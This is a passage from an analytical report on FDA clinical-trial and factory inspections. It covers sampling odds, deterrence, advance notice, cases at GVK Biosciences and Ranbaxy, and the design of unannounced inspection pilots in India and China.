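An agency can combine random and targeted inspections. The FDA's drug centre made about 405 routine inspections a year in 2017–2023. If it chose 40 of them at random each year, it would have 200 random inspections after five years. If ten of those found serious violations, the estimated rate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 percent. The centre would give up about a tenth of its targeted inspections, some of which would have found problems. The idea is not new to the FDA. The HHS Office of Inspector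 General found that the device centre's database in 2000–2005 included "probability sampling" among its codes for why an inspection took place.

### The chance of drawing a bad site

Suppose a trial has N sites, D of them have a serious violation, and the FDA inspects n sites chosen at random. Assume for now that an inspector who visits a bad site always finds the violation. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad site is

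P = 1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. For example, four sites make six possible pairs, so C(4, 2) = 6. The top of the fraction is the number of samples that contain only good sites, and the bottom is the number of all possible samples. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing every bad site, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of catching at least one.

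Take a trial with 150 sites, five of them bad, and nine inspections. The first site drawn is good with probability 145/150. If it is, 144 good sites remain among 149, and so on for nine draws:

145/150 × 144/149 × … × 137/142 = 0.73

So the FDA has a 73 percent chance of visiting nine good sites and a 27 percent chance of finding at least one bad one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad site, it would have to inspect 67 sites, nearly half of those in the trial. The table shows how much this depends on the number of bad sites.

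| Bad sites among 150 | Chance of a find with 3 inspections | With 9 inspections | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 143 |
| 5 | 10% | 27% | 67 |
| 15 | 27% | 62% | 26 |
| 50 | 71% | 98% | 8 |

A handful of visits is likely to reveal a problem that affects a third of the sites, such as a protocol instruction that many of them misread, but unlikely to find one dishonest clinic. Even if 41 of the 150 sites were bad, nine random inspections would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. Nine clean visits therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that more than a quarter of the sites are bad.

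The same formula shows how much good targeting can help. Suppose a tool ranks the 150 sites by risk and all five bad ones are in the top 30. If the FDA draws its nine inspections from those 30, the chance of finding at least one bad site rises from 27 to 86 percent. If only two of the five are in the top 30, the chance is 52 percent. If none are, it is zero, and the agency will get nine clean reports despite the five bad sites. CISST's published results do not show whether it performs more like the first case or the last.

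### When inspectors miss the violation

In practice an inspector can visit a bad site and find nothing wrong. Let q be the detection rate, the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists at the site. If the sample happens to contain k bad sites, and inspectors succeed or fail at each independently, they miss all of them with probability (1 − q)^k. The formula then has to average over every possible k:

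P = 1 − Σ [C(D, k) × C(N−D, n−k) / C(N, n)] × (1 − q)^k

If q is 0.5, the nine inspections in the example have a 14 percent chance of finding a violation, down from 27 percent. The chance with 67 inspections falls from 95 percent to 72 percent, and it takes 136 inspections to reach 95 percent again. Even inspecting all 150 sites gives only a 97 percent chance, because there is a 3 percent chance that inspectors would miss the violation at all five bad sites.

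The value of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true q for trial inspections is unknown. But q must be well below 1 for many violations, if only because inspectors often read just a sample of the files. Suppose a site has 30 participants, three of them with false readings, and the inspector reads ten files chosen at random. By the formula above (with N = 30, D = 3 and n = 10), she has a 72 percent chance of opening at least one of the false files. Even then, she may not notice the problem if someone has altered the nurse's notes to match. Advance notice lowers q by giving a site time to make such changes.

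### When cheating stops paying

Inspections can also work on sites that nobody visits, if the prospect of a visit keeps them honest. A simple model shows how strong that prospect has to be. Suppose a site gains G by cheating, for example by enrolling ineligible patients because the sponsor pays for each one. An inspector comes with probability p and finds the violation with probability q, in which case the site loses L. On average, cheating then brings in

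G − p × q × L

The site gains nothing by cheating if p × q × L exceeds G, or in other words if L is greater than G / (p × q). With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the product is 0.005, so L must exceed 200 times G. If inventing one patient earned a clinic $5,000, the loss on being caught would have to be more than $1 million. (If the clinic also had to give back the $5,000, the multiple would be 199, so that detail hardly matters.)

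The model assumes that the site is a calculating business that knows its odds, but real sites may not know them. Behaviour depends on the doctor's estimate of p. A doctor who thinks inspectors visit one site in ten needs a loss of only 20 times the gain to stay honest, while one who thinks they visit one in a thousand needs a loss of 2,000 times the gain. The true p also varies a lot between sites. Inspectors are far more likely to visit a large American site in a pivotal trial than a small foreign one, for which no realistic penalty would satisfy the condition.

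A sponsor that tolerates bad sites is more likely to be caught than any one of those sites, because inspectors could find the problem at any of them. The FDA inspects at least one site for almost every new product. In the example above with perfect detection, each bad site has a 6 percent chance of being visited, but the chance that inspectors find at least one of the sponsor's bad sites is 27 percent. The sponsor may also have far more to lose, since a doubtful site can delay an application or cause it to fail. Inspections therefore probably deter misconduct at small sites mainly through the sponsor, which can send its own monitors to any site.

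Many violations are not choices at all, which is a harder problem for the model. The 104 OAI letters that Jung and colleagues studied contained 224 citations, including 74 for not following the protocol or related commitments, 71 for poor or withheld records, and only 12 for falsification. Those numbers probably understate deliberate cheating, because people try to hide it. Still, *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials* also attributes systematic errors at sites to causes such as misread protocols, badly calibrated devices and insufficient training. *Investigator Responsibilities in Clinical Research* lists weak supervision and overworked staff among the risk factors for breaking the rules.

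The threat of a penalty can deter some of this carelessness. A clinic saves money by skimping on training and double-checking, and a larger L may lead it to stop. But a penalty can't make a doctor correct a mistake he doesn't know he is making. Somebody has to look at his records and tell him, which a monitor from the sponsor can do while the trial is still running.

### What a serious finding costs

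The deterrence condition also depends on whether a serious finding leads to a serious loss. Often it does not, because the centre that assigned the inspection gives it a milder classification than the inspectors recommended. According to GAO, the drug centre did this from fiscal 2012 to 2020 for nearly 60 percent of the clinical research inspections for which inspectors had recommended OAI. In the routine inspections of 2017–2023, it kept only eight of 26 such recommendations. It was already overruling most of them in 2000–2005, when the device centre revised only 23 percent of those it received.

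Some of the downgrades are surely right. FDA officials told GAO that a site may later send documents it couldn't find during the visit. Missing a test can also violate one protocol but not another, if the first says a doctor must run it at a certain time and the second says the doctor may. McGuire and colleagues contrast a patient slightly over the maximum weight who comes to no harm with an underweight patient whose kidneys are damaged by a drug with a narrow safe dose. The centre's reviewers know the drug and the trial, which an inspector may not.

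But the process also discourages inspectors from recommending OAI. Ten of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed described gathering extra evidence or holding repeated discussions to support such a recommendation. Four pointed out that they had five days to write it up, including a supervisor's review, instead of the 30 normally allowed for other reports. Six felt that some of those they inspected were not being held accountable. These are a few people's impressions, and an inspector whose recommendation has been overruled is not neutral. Still, the extra work and shorter deadline are real incentives to choose the milder classification.

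Disqualification, which bars a doctor from receiving experimental drugs, is rarer still. In 2000–2005 the FDA's three medical product centres classified 348 inspections as OAI. They responded with 244 warning letters, 57 untitled letters and 26 disqualification letters, and they disqualified the data in two cases, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. A disqualification letter only opens the proceedings, but News On 6's *Safety Of Drug Trials Doesn't Get Much FDA Scrutiny* (2007), a wire story about the findings, reported the 26 letters as 26 disqualified investigators. In the later period that Jung and colleagues studied, ten clinical investigators received such a letter, and the FDA eventually disqualified eight of them.

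If disqualification were the only loss that a site cared about, and one serious finding in 13 led to a letter, as in 2000–2005, the multiple in the deterrence condition would rise from 200 to about 2,700. That multiple is too high for a deliberate cheat, because most serious findings concern sloppy work, and the FDA reserves disqualification for repeated or deliberate violations and false reports. Among the clinical investigators in the 2010–2015 data, there were 12 citations for falsification and ten letters that opened disqualification proceedings. The two groups may not be identical, but a doctor probably faces a high risk of being barred if the FDA can prove falsification. The difficulty of proving it is more likely to weaken deterrence.

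For everyone else, the usual penalty is a warning letter, which FDA metrics for fiscal 2023 describe as "informal and advisory". These letters are public, however, so sponsors can read them before choosing their next sites.

The threat of losing future trials matters only to doctors who want to run more. FDA officials told GAO that many clinical investigators take part in only one study. Jung and colleagues found that 63 of 90 clinical investigators (70 percent) were no longer running trials regulated by the drug centre when the FDA followed up their OAI letters. The letters could have ended their careers as investigators, but many might have stopped anyway, and 17 had retired or resigned. The study does not include a comparison with similar doctors who had received no letter, which would help to settle the question.

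The FDA did inspect all 27 who continued. None received another OAI; 16 had no violations cited and 11 were classified as "voluntary action indicated". Nine of those 11 had repeated a kind of violation cited in the original letter, though in a less serious form. The FDA therefore does seem to use inspection history to choose whom to inspect, at least after the most serious findings.

Whatever classification a site receives, reviewers may exclude its data, recalculate the result without it, or ask for more information or inspections. A preliminary FDA analysis cited by GAO found that reviewers recommended such steps for 21 percent of the brand-name applications that had inspections in fiscal 2015–2019, making them far more common than the formal disqualification of data. These steps have little effect on the site itself, but they can hurt the sponsor, which gives sponsors a reason to avoid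 careless sites.

### China's self-inspection order of 2015

Chinese sponsors faced much higher odds of inspection in July 2015. The country's drug regulator ordered the sponsors of about 1,600 pending applications to check their own trial data and report the results, and warned them that inspections would follow. Sponsors who found problems could withdraw their applications before an inspector arrived. Most of the applications were withdrawn or rejected. The usual figure for withdrawals is about 80 percent, although counts differ depending on their date and whether they include rejections.

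In the deterrence condition, the order raised p from a small number to nearly 1. If q is 0.5, the loss then has to exceed only twice the gain, instead of 200 times the gain. Sponsors could also avoid the loss altogether by withdrawing, so a sponsor with doubtful data would have been foolish to stay.

Nobody can tell from the withdrawals how much of the data was false, though some press accounts treated the 80 percent as the share of trials with fabricated data. Sponsors that had fabricated results had good reason to withdraw, but so did sponsors whose hospitals had lost the original records or whose honest trials fell short of the required standard. Others may have decided that defending a minor generic drug was not worth the cost. The order also combined near-certain inspection with a threat of penalties and an easy way to withdraw, so the withdrawals cannot be attributed to the inspections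 alone.

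## What advance notice changes and why it is given

China's regulator gave sponsors time to act before its inspectors came, and many used it to withdraw their applications. Advance notice of an inspection also gives trial sites time to act, though usually only days. Sites can use those days to correct some faults and to destroy or forge some evidence, but they cannot alter other evidence.

### What a site can change before the inspector arrives

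Before an inspection, a factory can clean a dirty mixing vessel, and a clinic can file loose papers, lock up the trial drug, or get a missing signature. If a doctor signs late and writes the true date, the correction is honest and the inspector can still see the lapse, but writing last year's date would be forgery.

*Prior Notification to FDA Regulated Industries of Impending Inspections*, an undated FDA directive to its field offices, explains why the agency traditionally gave no warning. It wanted to see normal daily activities, and it assumed that some dishonest operators would use a warning to make temporary corrections. Such corrections can do some good, since a locked cupboard is safer than an open one, but they may not outlast the visit.

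Few serious violations at trial sites can be corrected, because most are in the past. A doctor can't undo last year's overdose or the enrollment of an ineligible patient. For such violations, advance notice helps only sites that are willing to hide them.

The simplest way to hide a record is to throw it away, though this is itself a violation because sites must keep their records. For device trials, they must do so for two years after the trial ends or after the records are no longer needed to support an application, whichever is later, according to the FDA's 2010 sheet. Someone who falsified data may still be better off discarding the record, because a nurse's note that contradicts the submitted reading suggests falsification, while a missing note suggests only bad filing. Some of the 71 citations for poor or withheld records in the study by Jung and colleagues may therefore have involved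 falsification that nobody could prove.

Forgery takes longer, because the new records have to agree with one another and with what the site has already sent to the sponsor. Suppose a clinic has 30 participants and a coordinator needs half a working day to rewrite one participant's file. If three files are false, she needs a day and a half, so five days' notice is plenty. If all 30 are false, she needs 15 working days, so five days is too short but 12 weeks is more than enough. Short notice is therefore more likely to expose wholesale fraud than a few invented readings.

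The invented case of participant 014, from the first section, shows what staff could do after the inspector's call and what might still expose them.

| Record at the site | What staff could do | What would still contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's note: pressure of 142 at screening | Rewrite it as 152 | The nurse's memory, or the audit trail if the note is electronic |
| Consent form dated 5 March | Replace it with one dated 3 March | The participant's own copy |
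| Drug log: 34 tablets returned | Change the number to 6 | The sponsor's count, if the site sent the tablets back |
| Hospital chart: emergency visit on 20 April | Remove it from the file | The hospital's original |

Everything in the right-hand column is outside the clinic's control, or at least hard to change, but an inspector has to think to look there. The 2008 edition of the FDA's instructions for inspecting clinical investigators tells inspectors to consult appointment books, which a coordinator who rewrites a chart may well forget to alter, as well as sign-in logs and screening lists. It also tells them to ask whether each participant received a copy of the consent form.

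The site also cannot alter the data that the sponsor has submitted. If the readings at one clinic vary too little to be real, rewriting the charts will not change the figures the FDA already holds.

### The electrocardiograms at GVK Biosciences

In May 2014, inspectors from the French medicines agency visited GVK Biosciences, a contract research firm in Hyderabad, India. GVK ran trials on volunteers to show that generic drugs reached the blood in the same amounts as the original brands. The inspectors found that staff had passed off electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from one volunteer as those of others. According to the European Medicines Agency, the manipulation went back at least five years. In January 2015, the agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines that relied on GVK's trials, although it had no evidence that any of them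 were harmful or ineffective.

An electrocardiogram filed under the wrong name can look normal on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares several volunteers' recordings and sees the same heartbeat twice. To remove the evidence, GVK would have had to make new recordings for trials that had ended years before, or discard the old ones and explain the gaps.

The GVK case shows that reused data can stay in a firm's files for years. It is unclear whether GVK knew that the inspectors were coming, though, so the case doesn't show that such evidence would remain after a firm was warned of an inspection.

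Even an unannounced inspection gives the site some notice once it has begun. A visit usually lasts several days, and by the first afternoon the staff know which trial and which files interest the inspector. She can reduce the risk that someone alters doubtful original records overnight by copying them on the first day.

### Notice for foreign factories

The best-known findings on notice concern drug factories. GAO reported in December 2019 that the FDA almost always inspected factories in the United States unannounced but gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice. Denigan-Macauley (2020) presented the findings again to the Senate in *COVID-19 Complicates Already Challenged FDA Foreign Inspection Program*, with the FDA's estimates for fiscal 2018.

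US-based inspectors generally gave foreign factories 12 weeks' notice. These inspectors took part in 73 percent of inspections in China, 90 percent in India and all inspections in other foreign countries. Staff at the FDA's offices in China and India gave zero to five days' notice. Since China and India accounted for 43 percent of foreign inspections in 2018, about nine in ten foreign inspections probably came with roughly 12 weeks' notice.

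GAO concluded that advance notice may have let manufacturers fix problems before the inspectors came, but it did not measure how often this happened. Comparing the results of domestic and foreign inspections would not isolate the effect of notice, because the factories differ in other ways. A better test is to vary the notice within one country, as the FDA began to do in India and China in March 2022. In May 2025 the FDA extended unannounced inspections to manufacturers in all foreign countries, according to Pharmaceutical Online (2025).

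### How a site can find out without a call

An inspector who wants to surprise a foreign site has to keep her travel plans from it. Many countries require business visitors to show an invitation letter from a local host to get a visa. If the inspected firm writes the letter, it knows roughly when she will come, and if it also books her hotel and sends a car to the airport, it knows the exact day.

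In May 2025, the FDA said it would clarify that inspectors must refuse lodging and transport arranged by the industry, including taxis and limousines, to protect the integrity of the process (*FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*). The rule should also make it harder for firms to learn when an inspector is arriving.

Translators are a harder problem. According to Denigan-Macauley, the FDA generally relied on translators supplied by the foreign factories, which had to have someone available on the right day. Inspectors told GAO that this arrangement made them doubt the translations' accuracy. One saw a greater risk of a conflict of interest when a factory's own employee translated, and some translators lacked the technical vocabulary. At a trial site, where the evidence is mostly handwritten notes and charts, an inspector who can't read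 the language depends even more on the translator. An independent translator would solve both the scheduling problem and the doubts about accuracy, but would cost more.

News can also travel between sites. Denigan-Macauley describes three-week trips on which US-based inspectors visited factories one after another, sometimes in three countries. Once inspectors reach the first factory, the next may hear that they are in the region. How often any of these leaks occurs is unknown.

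Trial sites can also get warning from the timing of a drug application. The FDA inspects many sites because a sponsor has applied to sell a drug. A large site in the main trial can therefore expect any visit to fall within the months of the FDA's review, and the sponsor can help it prepare. If an inspector then calls one site, its staff can tell the sponsor, which can alert the others.

The site would still have this warning if the FDA arrived unannounced. It would lose only the exact date and the details that the FDA gives in its call, which according to Anantha include the protocols the inspection will cover. A hospital that runs 40 trials would have to go through all of its files to prepare for an unspecified visit, but after the call it knows which ones matter. The FDA could make its notice less useful to the site without shortening it, by giving the date but not the protocols. The agency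 would then lose some of the convenience of having the right records ready.

### What the FDA tells trial sites

The FDA conducts both announced and unannounced inspections, according to its BIMO guidance (draft June 2024, final December 2025). In practice it generally announces them, at home and abroad. The FDA phones domestic sites, and phones or emails foreign ones further in advance because its inspectors need clearance for each country. It may give no notice if a warning "may impact the inspection".

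The guidance calls for notice within a "reasonable time" but gives no number of days. The 2026 edition of the FDA's Investigations Operations Manual, its main handbook for inspectors, says that notice for domestic inspections should generally be at least five calendar days. Anantha's training slides for clinical investigators say "up to 5 days", which makes five days the maximum rather than the minimum. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2024) tells its researchers that average notice is between two and 24 days, so practice probably varies.

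Under the FDA manual, an inspector in most programmes needs a supervisor's agreement to announce a visit and must explain the reason in her report, unless her instructions already call for notice. The need for agreement and a reason applies to most American drug factories, but the instructions for trial sites call for notice. Under the 2008 programme for clinical investigators, inspectors announce their visits unless the assignment says otherwise, and Anantha described the same practice in 2024.

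In the same 2008 programme, the FDA also tells inspectors to keep the time between the first call and the visit as short as possible, which shows that it saw a drawback to long notice even where it thought some notice was useful.

The manual also requires notice for some BIMO inspections and warns that it may be inappropriate for others. Its 2008 edition required the FDA to announce inspections of sponsors and their monitors. European and British regulators similarly announce most trial inspections and often ask for documents beforehand, but they can inspect at short notice or without notice if they suspect a serious problem.

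These sources don't show how much notice foreign trial sites usually get. GAO's 12-week figure is for factories. Inspectors travelling to a clinic need the same visas, so the notice may well be similar, but the guidance says only that it is longer than for domestic sites.

### The reasons for giving notice

The FDA says it calls ahead mainly to confirm the location and make sure that the right records and people will be there. In its manual, the agency says that the call is not an appointment and tells inspectors not to use that word.

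The need to retrieve records is a good reason to give trial sites notice. A trial may have ended years earlier, with its paper files in a warehouse and its electronic data in a system that nobody at the clinic still uses. Anantha's list of subjects for the call includes the location of records, access to computers, a workspace, the internet and a scanner. If none of this is ready, an inspector could spend her first day waiting.

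In the earlier example of a site with three false files among 30, an inspector who read ten files had a 72 percent chance of opening at least one of the false ones. If she reads two files a day and loses one of her five days by arriving unannounced, the chance drops to 62 percent. Notice would save that day, but it would also give the site time to rewrite the false files. If more than about one cheating site in seven would rewrite them successfully, the inspector is better off arriving unannounced. Nobody knows the true proportion.

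An inspector also does not need every record on the first morning. She can start with the consent forms and the drug log while the clinic sends for the rest. A call one or two days ahead would often give the clinic enough time to get boxes out of storage, and the warehouse's log would show when it took them out. Sites are also supposed to be ready at all times. UCSF tells its researchers to keep organised files for every study for this reason, and Anantha ends her talk with similar advice.

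Advance notice also helps ensure that the staff an inspector needs are available. The FDA's directive on prior notification gives the example of blood banks in rural hospitals, where an inspector might travel a long way only to find that the one person who could answer her questions was busy elsewhere or away. At a clinic, the responsible doctor may be in surgery or on holiday. An inspector can read charts without him, but only he can answer some questions, such as why he enrolled a particular patient. This is a reason to check that he will be in town that week, but doing so does not require weeks of notice.

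The best argument against giving no notice is that an unannounced inspection can disrupt patients' visits. A small clinic may have one coordinator, who both looks after the files and sees the participants. If she spends the day with an inspector, the clinic may have to cancel a visit. Trial protocols often require measurements within a few days of a set date, so the inspection could cause a protocol deviation, which is something inspectors look for. A day's warning would give the clinic time to find cover. Without warning, the inspector can still work around the appointments, since most of an inspector's work is reading. A clinic that is giving patients an experimental drug should already have someone who can take over when the coordinator is ill.

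The cost of wasted travel is easier to estimate. If one unannounced trip in ten failed completely, the average cost of a successful inspection would rise from $40,000, the figure for fiscal 2008, to about $44,000. With a fixed budget, the FDA would then complete 10 percent fewer inspections. To find as many violations as before, its inspectors would have to raise their detection rate from, say, 50 percent to 56 percent. If notice does help sites hide violations, that is a modest improvement.

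A one-in-ten risk of finding nobody useful is a pessimistic guess for a busy hospital, which is nearly always open. The manual advises inspectors who plan an unannounced visit to check the firm's registration, website and opening hours before they travel. For a closed trial at a small private practice, the risk is greater. The FDA could reduce the loss from a wasted trip by planning a second inspection nearby.

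Inspectors' safety is a weak reason for giving advance notice. According to the FDA's manual, threats and assaults against its staff are extremely rare. Before any visit, inspectors check the site's file for past incidents. If they are worried, they draw up a safety plan with their managers, which may involve the local police. None of these precautions requires calling the site, and a call might increase the danger if the site has something to hide.

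The FDA points out that visas take weeks, but an inspector can start preparing long before the site is told. She could apply for her visa in March and phone the clinic in May, three days before she arrives. The visa requires early notice only if she needs an invitation from the clinic itself, and a government office or the US embassy might be able to provide one instead, if the host country accepted it.

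The directive on prior notification says that warning foreign facilities and some laboratories saved labour and money and had "not compromised the inspection". It offers no evidence for this, and the FDA could have known it only by comparing announced inspections with unannounced ones. The directive also says that advantages to the FDA will remain the only criterion for giving notice. By that standard, the practical reasons for notice justify calling most trial sites a few days ahead but not 12 weeks ahead, and they matter little when the FDA already suspects falsification.

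### Delay and refusal

Notice would help a dishonest site much more if the site could keep postponing the visit. The FDA manual therefore lets the inspector decide whether to reschedule a domestic inspection, and says the new date should be within five calendar days of the old one. A site that gets five days' notice and one postponement has at most ten days to prepare. Under the 2008 programme, inspectors had to report any attempt by a clinical investigator to delay by more than ten working days without a good reason. The FDA's 2025 guidance adds that a site can't put off an inspection by failing to acknowledge the call.

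Section 301(f) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it illegal to refuse an inspection. Since 2012, the law has also treated a drug as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if the owner or operator of the facility that makes or holds it delays, denies or limits an inspection. Congress later extended this rule to medical devices. In June 2024, the FDA issued guidance on what counts as delaying, denying, limiting or refusing an inspection. *Knock, Knock* (Wicks and Walsh, 2024), a law-firm article on BIMO inspections, warns that the rule may also apply when someone is slow to produce records without a reasonable explanation.

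The 2008 programme sets out what an inspector does when a clinic refuses to let her in. She first explains the rules. If the clinic still refuses, she gives the notice of inspection to the most responsible person there, leaves and reports the refusal. The agency can then seek a warrant. If the clinic lets her in but withholds records, she carries on with the rest of the inspection and reports that records were withheld. Persistent stalling also counts as a refusal.

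These steps take time, which a site could use to destroy evidence. But an open refusal would show the FDA where to look, so a careful cheat would do better with small delays that sound reasonable, such as a missing key or a forgotten password. Such delays work best when the inspector has to leave on a fixed date. Denigan-Macauley reports that US-based inspectors could rarely extend a foreign factory inspection, because it would take time from the next one. If a factory wastes two days of a five-day visit, the inspector may be unable to make them up. Staff based in China and India, and inspectors working in the United States, generally visited one factory at a time and could stay longer.

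The FDA's legal powers are also weaker abroad. A warrant from an American court has no force in another country, so inspectors depend on the consent of both the site and the host government. If the government withholds a visa, the site has not refused the inspection.

The FDA can still penalise a site that refuses inspection. It can stop a foreign factory's drugs at the border or disregard a trial's data. Its regulations allow it to accept a foreign trial that began without its permission only if it can inspect the site to check the data when it considers that necessary. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to make their important sites cooperate, and they can write access for inspectors into their contracts.

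The threat is weaker for a small clinic. If four of a trial's 800 patients came from one site, the sponsor could exclude their data with little effect on the result. The clinic's doctor might lose future work from that sponsor, but he would avoid a public finding of falsification. As with the withdrawals in China, the doubtful data would disappear and nobody would find out what was wrong with them.

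## The unannounced inspection programmes in India and China

The FDA has run two programmes of surprise inspections abroad, and both covered drug factories rather than trial sites. The first ran in India in 2014 and 2015. The second began there in 2022 and later extended to China. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) describes the second as a pilot at factories that make drugs for people.

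In September 2026, after three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, four senior FDA officials promised more oversight of foreign trial sites, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. Mondaq's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil And Oversight Tools On Global Clinical Trial Data*, a law-firm summary of the plan, adds that the FDA will inspect more Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people. Neither article mentions surprise visits. Under FDA guidance, its inspectors can arrive at a trial site without notice, so they may have surprised some foreign clinics, but all the results below come from factories.

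### Short notice in India, 2014–2015

In January 2014, the FDA cut its notice for drug inspections in India to one business day or less, according to GAO. Altaf Lal, who ran the agency's India office, had proposed the change. In an excerpt from her book *Bottle of Lies*, the journalist Eban (2019) reports that Lal had learned of factories with written instructions for staff to falsify records before FDA visits. Hotel staff passed on inspectors' itineraries, and executives of different companies shared this information in a WhatsApp group.

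The companies had been booking the inspectors' hotels, so shorter notice alone would have achieved little. The FDA and the State Department therefore took over the travel arrangements, including the invitation letters for visas. Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal booked trips through the US embassy because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking details of them.

The first surprise visit was to a factory owned by Ranbaxy, which had sold generic Lipitor tablets containing fragments of glass. Agrawal had planned it for a Monday in early January but moved it to the Sunday because he feared a leak. Two inspectors walked into the laboratory and found dozens of workers backdating records of training, cleaning and laboratory tests. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. The FDA sent a warning letter and blocked the factory's drugs from the United States.

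This scene is the most direct evidence of what a factory can do with notice. The workers were preparing for a visit that was officially a surprise, and they expected to finish within a day. If the inspectors had come on the Monday, they might have found complete files, and the FDA would have recorded the visit as unannounced. But this was one factory, with a known history of contamination, so we can't tell from it how common such forgery was.

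The FDA ended the initiative in August 2015 (July, in Eban's account). It told GAO that the initiative covered only one country and lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating it. The agency also wanted to analyse the data it had collected, including the initiative's effects on its own resources and on the industry in India. The lack of a protocol was a fault, though the FDA could have written one and continued the initiative.

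Others suspect different motives. Eban points to political pressure to approve more cheap generic drugs. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Send Follow Up Letter to FDA*, the FDA believed surprise visits were an obstacle to closer collaboration with India. Either motive could have played a part alongside the stated reasons, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether it did.

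The FDA kept two of the initiative's practices. It had colleagues brief inspectors before each trip, and it stopped involving factories in visas and hotel bookings. Ten years later, it still saw a need to clarify that inspectors must refuse hotels and cars from the industry, so the second practice may not have been followed everywhere.

### The reported rise in serious findings

Eban writes that the share of inspections classified as "official action indicated" (OAI) rose by almost 60 percent under the initiative. She doesn't give the starting rate or the number of inspections, so the share could have risen from 5 to 8 percent, for example, or from 20 to 32 percent. If there were only a few dozen inspections, either rise could be due to chance.

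The choice of factories is a more serious problem. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing*, the FDA selected for the programme sites that it believed had significant issues. An agency that visits factories it already suspects will find more violations, however much notice it gives.

Suppose a fifth of factories are troubled, and that inspections end in Official Action Indicated (OAI) 30 percent of the time at those factories and 5 percent of the time at the rest. Suppose also that advance notice has no effect on the result.

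| Period | Visits to troubled factories | Visits to other factories | Overall OAI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| During the programme | 44% | 56% | 16% |

The OAI rate rises by 60 percent only because the inspectors went to different places.

Something similar happened during the pandemic, when the share of the FDA's drug inspections that ended in OAI rose from 13 percent in fiscal 2019 to 30 percent in fiscal 2021, according to GAO. The number of OAI results did not increase, but the FDA had postponed most routine inspections and kept many of those prompted by a specific problem. This change in the mix of inspections more than doubled the rate, even though the agency was by then announcing all its inspections, at home and abroad.

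The 60 percent figure therefore isn't a valid estimate of the effect of short notice. Surprise may still have caused part of the rise, since inspectors saw the forgery at Ranbaxy only because they arrived a day early. To measure how much, the FDA would have had to announce its visits to some equally suspicious factories and compare the results.

### The second pilot as an experiment

Congress revived the idea in December 2020, directing the FDA to spend $3.5 million of its fiscal 2021 budget on pilots of unannounced and short-notice inspections in India and China, building on the 2014 initiative. In December 2022, Congress told the agency to increase unannounced surveillance inspections of foreign drug factories and to evaluate the effect of announcing inspections. According to Sweeney's summary, the evaluation must cover the number and type of violations, the costs and benefits, and the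 barriers to treating foreign and domestic factories alike.

The FDA's existing records were a poor basis for such an evaluation. In 2019, GAO found that the agency did not systematically track which foreign inspections were unannounced. The FDA added a field for this to its database in June 2020.

To prevent a repeat of the first initiative's faults, GAO also recommended in January 2022 that the FDA follow five practices for designing a pilot: set measurable objectives, decide in advance what data to collect and how, plan the analysis, consider whether the results would carry over to wider use, and keep the people affected informed. HHS agreed, and GAO later found that the FDA had adopted all five.

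Inspections began in India in March 2022. In April they were still on hold in China because of COVID-19 restrictions, as RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* reported. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, told a House subcommittee that the agency planned to report on "hundreds" of unannounced or short-notice inspections, according to Citeline's *Surprise US FDA Facility Inspections Resume In India*.

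The pilot runs in three phases in each country and has two arms. In the unannounced arm, factories get 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes under an hour. In the preannounced arm, they get eight weeks or more. The FDA aims for about 250 inspections in each arm across the two countries. It records what inspectors observe, surveys them, and tracks the time and money each inspection takes. It evaluates each phase separately and will complete the final evaluation only after all phases end.

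This design is much better than the 2014 one because it includes announced inspections in the same countries over the same years. Several features could still make the result less clear.

Visits in the unannounced arm come with very different amounts of notice. Ranbaxy's workers expected to finish their forgeries in a day, so 72 hours' notice could be enough time for a factory to do the same. If many visits in this arm come with two or three days' warning, the pilot will understate how much inspectors can find when they give no notice. The FDA could check this by analysing visits with no notice separately.

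The pilot also compares only unannounced inspections with those announced eight weeks ahead, so it won't show what happens with one or two weeks' notice, or with the roughly five days that American trial sites usually get. If the unannounced inspections find more violations, it will still be unclear whether the results of giving five days' notice would be closer to those of giving none or of giving eight weeks.

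For safety, the FDA sends two inspectors on each unannounced visit, whereas most of its past inspections had only one. If announced visits in the pilot still have one inspector, the comparison mixes the effect of surprise with the effect of a second inspector. Suppose a single inspector has a 50 percent chance of finding a violation. Two working independently would have a 75 percent chance, even if notice made no difference. Sending two inspectors on announced visits too would remove this problem but cost more.

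Individual inspectors also differ in how often they find problems. House Republicans analysed FDA inspections in India and China from January 2014 to April 2024 by inspectors with at least ten inspections in either country, according to New India Abroad's *E&C Republicans seek more information from FDA*. The resulting *Letter to the Honorable Robert M. Califf* singled out some inspectors with a reputation for thoroughness, who found no compliance issues in only 6.7 to 11.4 percent of their inspections in China and zero to 9.5 percent in India. Among all foreign drug inspections in fiscal 2018–2020, about a third ended without deficiencies. Tougher assignments may explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to hide a modest effect of notice if the stricter inspectors do mostly announced or mostly unannounced inspections.

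The published descriptions of the pilot do not make clear how the FDA decides which factories get notice. If it chooses at random, the factories that get notice should be similar on average to those that don't. If managers choose, they may pick the factories they distrust for surprise visits, as the agency did in 2014.

Even with a fair draw, the pilot would be somewhat small. Suppose 10 percent of announced inspections end in OAI and surprise raises the true rate to 16 percent, a 60 percent increase like the one Eban reports. With 250 inspections in each arm, the FDA would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. Surprise would have to raise the rate to about 19 percent for that chance to reach 80 percent. Comparing the number and seriousness of the inspectors' observations would probably give a clearer answer, because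 most inspections produce some observations and few end in OAI.

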